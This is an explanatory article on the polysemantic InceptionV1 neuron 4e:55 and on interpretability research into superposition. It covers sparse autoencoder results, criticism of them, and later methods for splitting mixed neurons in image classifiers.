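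He saw examples from the whole range of activation because, according to the paper, many mixed neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged by their strongest examples alone. The published evidence on 4e:55 comes from its strongest activations, so the neuron may well have other, undescribed meanings.

Ratings from one person, who was also an author, are weak evidence, so the team added an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples, then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to predict which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

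When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept only 79% of the benefit it gets from that layer. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comment appears with the paper, repeated the work on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable features. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of his features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%, while the rest were spread over many neurons. If mixed4e is similar, its "cat face" direction is a pattern across many neurons, including 4e:55, rather than 4e:55 with a small correction.

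Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train models without mixed neurons, which Olah and colleagues had hoped for in 2020. They gave up because of cases like this one. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition. Image classifiers normally train on the same kind of loss, so a neuron like 4e:55 could also arise this way.

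### How much the neuron contributed

This experiment descends from the work on 4e:55. Chris Olah co-wrote the 2017 and 2020 articles, *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the 2023 paper. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original attempt to reverse engineer InceptionV1. 4e:55 was the best-known example of this problem, which dictionary learning was meant to solve.

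The method came from outside the research on 4e:55. In 1997, 20 years before anyone had published a picture of the neuron, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described sparse coding with more directions than dimensions as a possible strategy of the brain's primary visual cortex. Bricken and colleagues (2023) cite Arora and colleagues (2018), who used sparse coding to find structure in word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and Yun and colleagues (2021), who applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, and Bricken and colleagues credit them for concentrating on that approach while Anthropic was still pursuing several. Trenton Bricken's interest in sparsity extended beyond polysemantic neurons. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*,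 his 2025 doctoral dissertation, treats sparsity as something that brains and AI systems have in common.

On balance, 4e:55 illustrated the dictionary learning work more than it motivated it. *Towards Monosemanticity* doesn't decompose the neuron or any other part of an image model, and its argument would lose little if its introduction used only the polysemantic neuron from a language model.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

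After the 2023 results, Olah called superposition "primarily an engineering problem". AISafety.info quotes the remark but notes that others, such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial model, and published the work in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. By 2026 the sceptics had considerably more evidence for their view.

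The 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues already showed that a good average score on the automated test of activations doesn't mean an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. They shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Its features got a higher median score than those of the real model. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which makes a feature very easy to explain. In response, the researchers also tested what features do to the output, which the autoencoder never sees during training. The shuffled model scored at chance on that test. When they held features of the real model at a high value, it produced text that matched the features' interpretations. Such tests are a reasonable answer to the problem, but they only help where researchers run them.

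Features also differ between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random weights and looked for the closest match to each feature. Features matched better than neurons, with a median correlation of 0.72 against 0.46, but half had no match above 0.72. The researchers suggest that the dictionaries may have divided broad features in different ways, or that the two transformers had learned different things. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful either. Nanda found a direction that recurred across random seeds but could not work out what it represented.

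Features may also not match the concepts that people assign to them. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, on the first letters of tokens. For each letter, they chose the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. That feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Their opening diagram includes an autoencoder unit that covers both tigers and cars, which resembles 4e:55, whether or not they intended it. Autoencoders were meant to eliminate this kind of mixing.

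Some criticism of sparse autoencoder features goes too far. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) selected 129 of 512 highly active features as relevant to whether a film review was positive, and described the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations. But a feature that reliably detects Arabic script would also fail that test, because it isn't relevant to whether a review is positive.

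A more radical challenge is that autoencoders may be unnecessary. Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, now says they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from the dog neurons. He also estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The 2023 rating, by contrast, had a median score of 0. The two results come from different models and tools, and they also use different thresholds. Cammarata says his figure depends heavily on how far one looks into weak activations, which the 2023 rating deliberately included.

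A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also describes neurons as sparse and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. That is compatible with a neuron like 4e:55, which could fire for cats in one image and cars in another without ever representing both at once. In practical tests, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

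One weakness in the case for neurons is that larger models have more of them to read for each token, even if each one is easy to interpret. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons overall. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

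## Attempts to separate mixed neurons in image models

Researchers first applied dictionary learning to InceptionV1 in 2024, a year after the results on language models. The method has separated a few mixed neurons in the network's early layers, and two researchers have trained dictionaries on mixed4e, the layer that contains 4e:55. But there seems to be no published breakdown of 4e:55 itself. Other groups have separated mixed neurons without a dictionary, mostly in newer image networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey from November, still calls polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to working out what causes what inside a network.

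### Dictionaries for the early layers

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, using about 5 billion activation vectors. She sampled ten positions per photograph and favoured those with strong activations, because most positions show background and produce little activation. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as input neurons. In mixed3a and mixed3b, they covered only one branch of the layer. For mixed3b, this was the 5×5 branch, which has 96 neurons, and the autoencoder had 768 features.

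For some orientations, mixed3b has no known curve detector that responds well. Gorton drew synthetic curves at many angles and radii and measured how each feature responded. Some features closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to the orientations those neurons miss. Because she controlled the drawings, this is better evidence than anything published on 4e:55.

Gorton also describes neurons that dictionaries separated into distinct features. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers had been unable to categorize, split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Gorton suspects that these examples are typical, but she did no systematic count, so it's unclear what share of mixed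 neurons a dictionary can separate.

### Neuron 359 of mixed3b

Her most detailed case is neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into three features. Two each detect curves in one orientation, but the third still responds to both.

Gorton suspected that this leftover feature resulted from a failure of the autoencoder. She trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. A higher penalty tends to shrink all activations, so the increase suggests that the single-curve features were replacing the double-curve feature.

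The L1 penalty could cause this, because it is smaller for one feature than for two that add up to the same activations. If a left-hand curve activates both neuron 359 and an ordinary left-curve neuron, a single "left curve" feature that points along both neurons incurs a smaller penalty than a double-curve feature plus a separate feature for the ordinary neuron.

A high enough penalty could suppress a genuine feature, because it would favour the single-curve features even if later layers used "a curve in either orientation" as a feature. Ruling this out would require checking how later neurons use neuron 359's output, and the paper doesn't report such a check. A dictionary for mixed4e might likewise contain a "cat", a "car" and a leftover "cat or car" feature. One dictionary with one penalty would then not be enough to explain 4e:55.

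Gorton trained on single branches because she expected each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable window size. She later trained an autoencoder on all branches of mixed3b together and found that this expectation was often wrong. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, some features had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. A preliminary run on mixed4e looked similar. If 4e:55 is a 1×1 channel, the other neurons that help represent "cat face" may therefore be in other branches, and a dictionary for the 1×1 branch alone would miss them.

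### Has anyone decomposed 4e:55?

Bozoukov trained his autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. They keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Each dictionary is 16 times the size of its layer, which gives 13,312 features for mixed4e. He trained each autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten most active positions in each photograph.

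He wanted to know what the branches specialize in. In mixed4b, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch mostly detect animals in particular poses, such as facing left or right. In mixed4e they seem specific to particular species, but he shows no examples from that layer and doesn't mention cars.

Bozoukov also traced a circuit through the earlier layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds one for dogs with fluffy white fur in mixed4d, along with two features that seem to detect dog legs. Features like these could plausibly produce 4e:55's response to animals, but his circuit ends at mixed4d, one layer before 4e:55.

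Neither paper decomposes 4e:55. Gorton also wrote a 2024 post about mixed5b, a later layer. According to Bozoukov, she extracted interpretable features from polysemantic neurons there and traced a circuit from mixed5a. She has trained autoencoders on every layer of the network, so a breakdown of 4e:55 may exist, either unpublished or in a little-read post.

A researcher with a dictionary for mixed4e could do the missing analysis with fairly little work, by ranking the dictionary's features by the 55th entry of their directions and looking at photographs for the top few dozen. If the superposition hypothesis is right, separate features for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts should be near the top, and each should also involve many other neurons. A single feature covering all three would suggest either that they share some visual property or that the dictionary had failed to separate them.

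### Sorting the images that excite a neuron

Sorting the photographs that most activate a single neuron takes less work than building a dictionary, which has to account for a whole layer. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this sorting in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, using Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1. They introduce the problem with the Distill neuron, which they describe as equally likely to respond to "car shields and cat paws", although neither Distill article measured whether the two responses were equally likely.

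One method takes the 100 photographs that most activate each neuron and compares the entire layer's activations on them, averaged over all positions. It groups photographs with similar activations, removes outliers, and averages the activations in each group. Each average defines a direction in the layer, called a concept vector.

Neuron 35 of layer Mixed 7b responds to apples and to sports pitches. The method gave one direction for each, and dropped a third group of three net-like pictures because a group needed at least five. The optimized image for the apple direction shows round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the one for the pitch direction shows large green squares. Eight people, three of them experts in the field, tried to spot an intruder among photographs for directions from the first eight neurons, and were right every time.

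That is good evidence that the groups make sense to people, though it comes from few raters and few neurons. The number of groups depends on a distance threshold that the user sets. For Neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, the threshold determines whether the method separates scuba divers from the rest. For 4e:55, it could likewise determine whether cat faces and cat legs count as one concept or two.

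Averaging over the whole photograph also includes objects unrelated to the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon. The photographs that activate it also contain boats or airplanes, which change the layer's activations and make the photographs seem less alike, even though the neuron detects the same feature in each.

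### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Dreyer and colleagues compare what drives the mixed neuron in each photograph. They calculate the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by its effect on the mixed neuron, then group the photographs by these contributions. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, the method splits a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars into two "virtual" neurons, without changing the network. It assigns a new photograph to whichever virtual neuron its contributions resemble more.

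*PURE* used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the pictures in each group were. Its groups scored as purer than those from sorting by activations, but no people rated them. The method also needs the number of groups in advance, and splitting neuron 1177 in two works badly because it seems to have three meanings. According to *PURE*, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer look clearly mixed by CLIP's measure. O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the neurons they examined, but they studied a different network and judged by eye.

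Two later methods turn the virtual neurons into real ones. In an invented example of how they work, a mixed neuron takes input from three earlier neurons with weights 2, 2 and 1. A cat activates the first and third, and a car activates the second and third. The contributions are (2, 0, 1) for the cat and (0, 2, 1) for the car, so the mixed neuron's output is 3 in both cases.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat a neuron as mixed if the cosine similarity of two such lists is below 0.5. Here it is 1/5 = 0.2. They replace the neuron with one copy that lacks the car-only weight and one that lacks the cat-only weight. Both copies keep the shared weight, so a third channel subtracts it once. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, whose team includes three of the same researchers, divide the shared weight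 between the copies instead:

| Channel | Weights | Output for a cat | Output for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Hesse and colleagues: cat copy | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Hesse and colleagues: car copy | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Hesse and colleagues: shared part, subtracted | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Bağcı and colleagues: cat copy | (2, 0, ½) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Bağcı and colleagues: car copy | (0, 2, ½) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

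The outputs of the two versions add up to the original 3, so the rest of the network behaves exactly as before. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this.

Hesse and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50. Channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47, just below their threshold. After the split, one new channel responded to clocks about as strongly as the original and barely to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Across all the mixed channels they found in that layer, the matching copy reached 114% or 125% of the original activation on average, and the other copy −9% or −21%. Feature visualization works on the copies because they are real channels, but the clock channel's image still contains some cauliflower.

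This method is limited because it defines concepts by class labels, two at a time. It could in principle separate cats from cars in 4e:55, since ImageNet has categories for both, but not cat faces from cat legs, which occur in the same categories.

Bağcı and colleagues' clustering method needs no labels and sets the number of groups automatically. In DINOv2, a more recent vision model, it split unit 28 into two parts and unit 286 into four. The new units averaged 64.9 on a score for how similar a unit's top images are, compared with 36.2 for the original neurons and 56.9 for the best of the sparse autoencoders. A plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored 19.3, below the original neurons, while a version that keeps a fixed number of features scored 47.6. Gorton's autoencoders resemble the L1 version and Bozoukov's resemble the fixed-number version, though the result may not carry over to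 InceptionV1. The similarity score relies on DINOv2's own representation of the images. When three AI models judged the images instead, the new units ranked second of twelve.

Splitting neurons one at a time can leave the same concept divided among the parts of many neurons. If "cat face" is spread over much of mixed4e, splitting 4e:55 would recover only that neuron's share of it. But the split could still show whether cats and cars excite 4e:55 through different inputs, which would be weight-based evidence that the Distill articles don't provide. Bağcı and colleagues' method works on 1×1 convolutions, so it would probably apply to 4e:55 directly. The split could still fail if cats and cars reach the neuron through the same mixed4d channels, which is possible if that layer's animal detectors also represent cars.

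### Measuring how mixed a neuron is

All these methods need a way to tell a mixed neuron from a pure one. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* proposes an index for this and applies it to ResNet-50. The procedure takes the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, sorts them into two to five clusters, and multiplies three scores. These measure how far apart the clusters are, how well they match class labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each one. Channel 1680 scores high because its patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage or textured backgrounds. Channel 1721 responds consistently to dog faces and scores lower.

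The index has serious problems. To show that the clusters aren't due to chance, the paper compares them with clusters found after rotating all the data points together. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be just as far apart as before, and the comparison can't test whether they arose by chance. The rankings are also unstable, since using 40 patches instead of 50 gives a ranking that correlates with the original at only about 0.42.

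An experiment on ten high-scoring neurons is also hard to interpret. Pasting in a patch from the same cluster raised a neuron's activation, but pasting in one from its other cluster lowered it, which is odd if both clusters excite the neuron strongly. The earlier finding that mixing increases with depth in ResNet-50 comes from this index, so it deserves little weight.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared single neurons with directions found by several methods. They used an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They scored each neuron or direction by the average similarity, as measured by another network, of the five images that excite it most. Higher scores are better. K-means, the simplest method, did best. It sorts activation vectors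 into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions averaged −0.0159, while those from the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188. The units are arbitrary, so the size of the gap means little. Both methods beat single neurons.

This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it sounds. K-means groups images with similar activations, and the score is higher when the images in a group are similar. A pure curve detector that fires for curves of every colour could therefore score worse than a cluster of images that happen to share a colour. The advantage of k-means over neurons was largest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by colour alone. They also found a gap between clusters and neurons in an untrained network, so part of the gap comes from the images and the architecture rather than from training. The score agrees reasonably well with human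 judgements only in early layers, in both ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, so it would be a poor measure of neurons in a layer as late as mixed4e.
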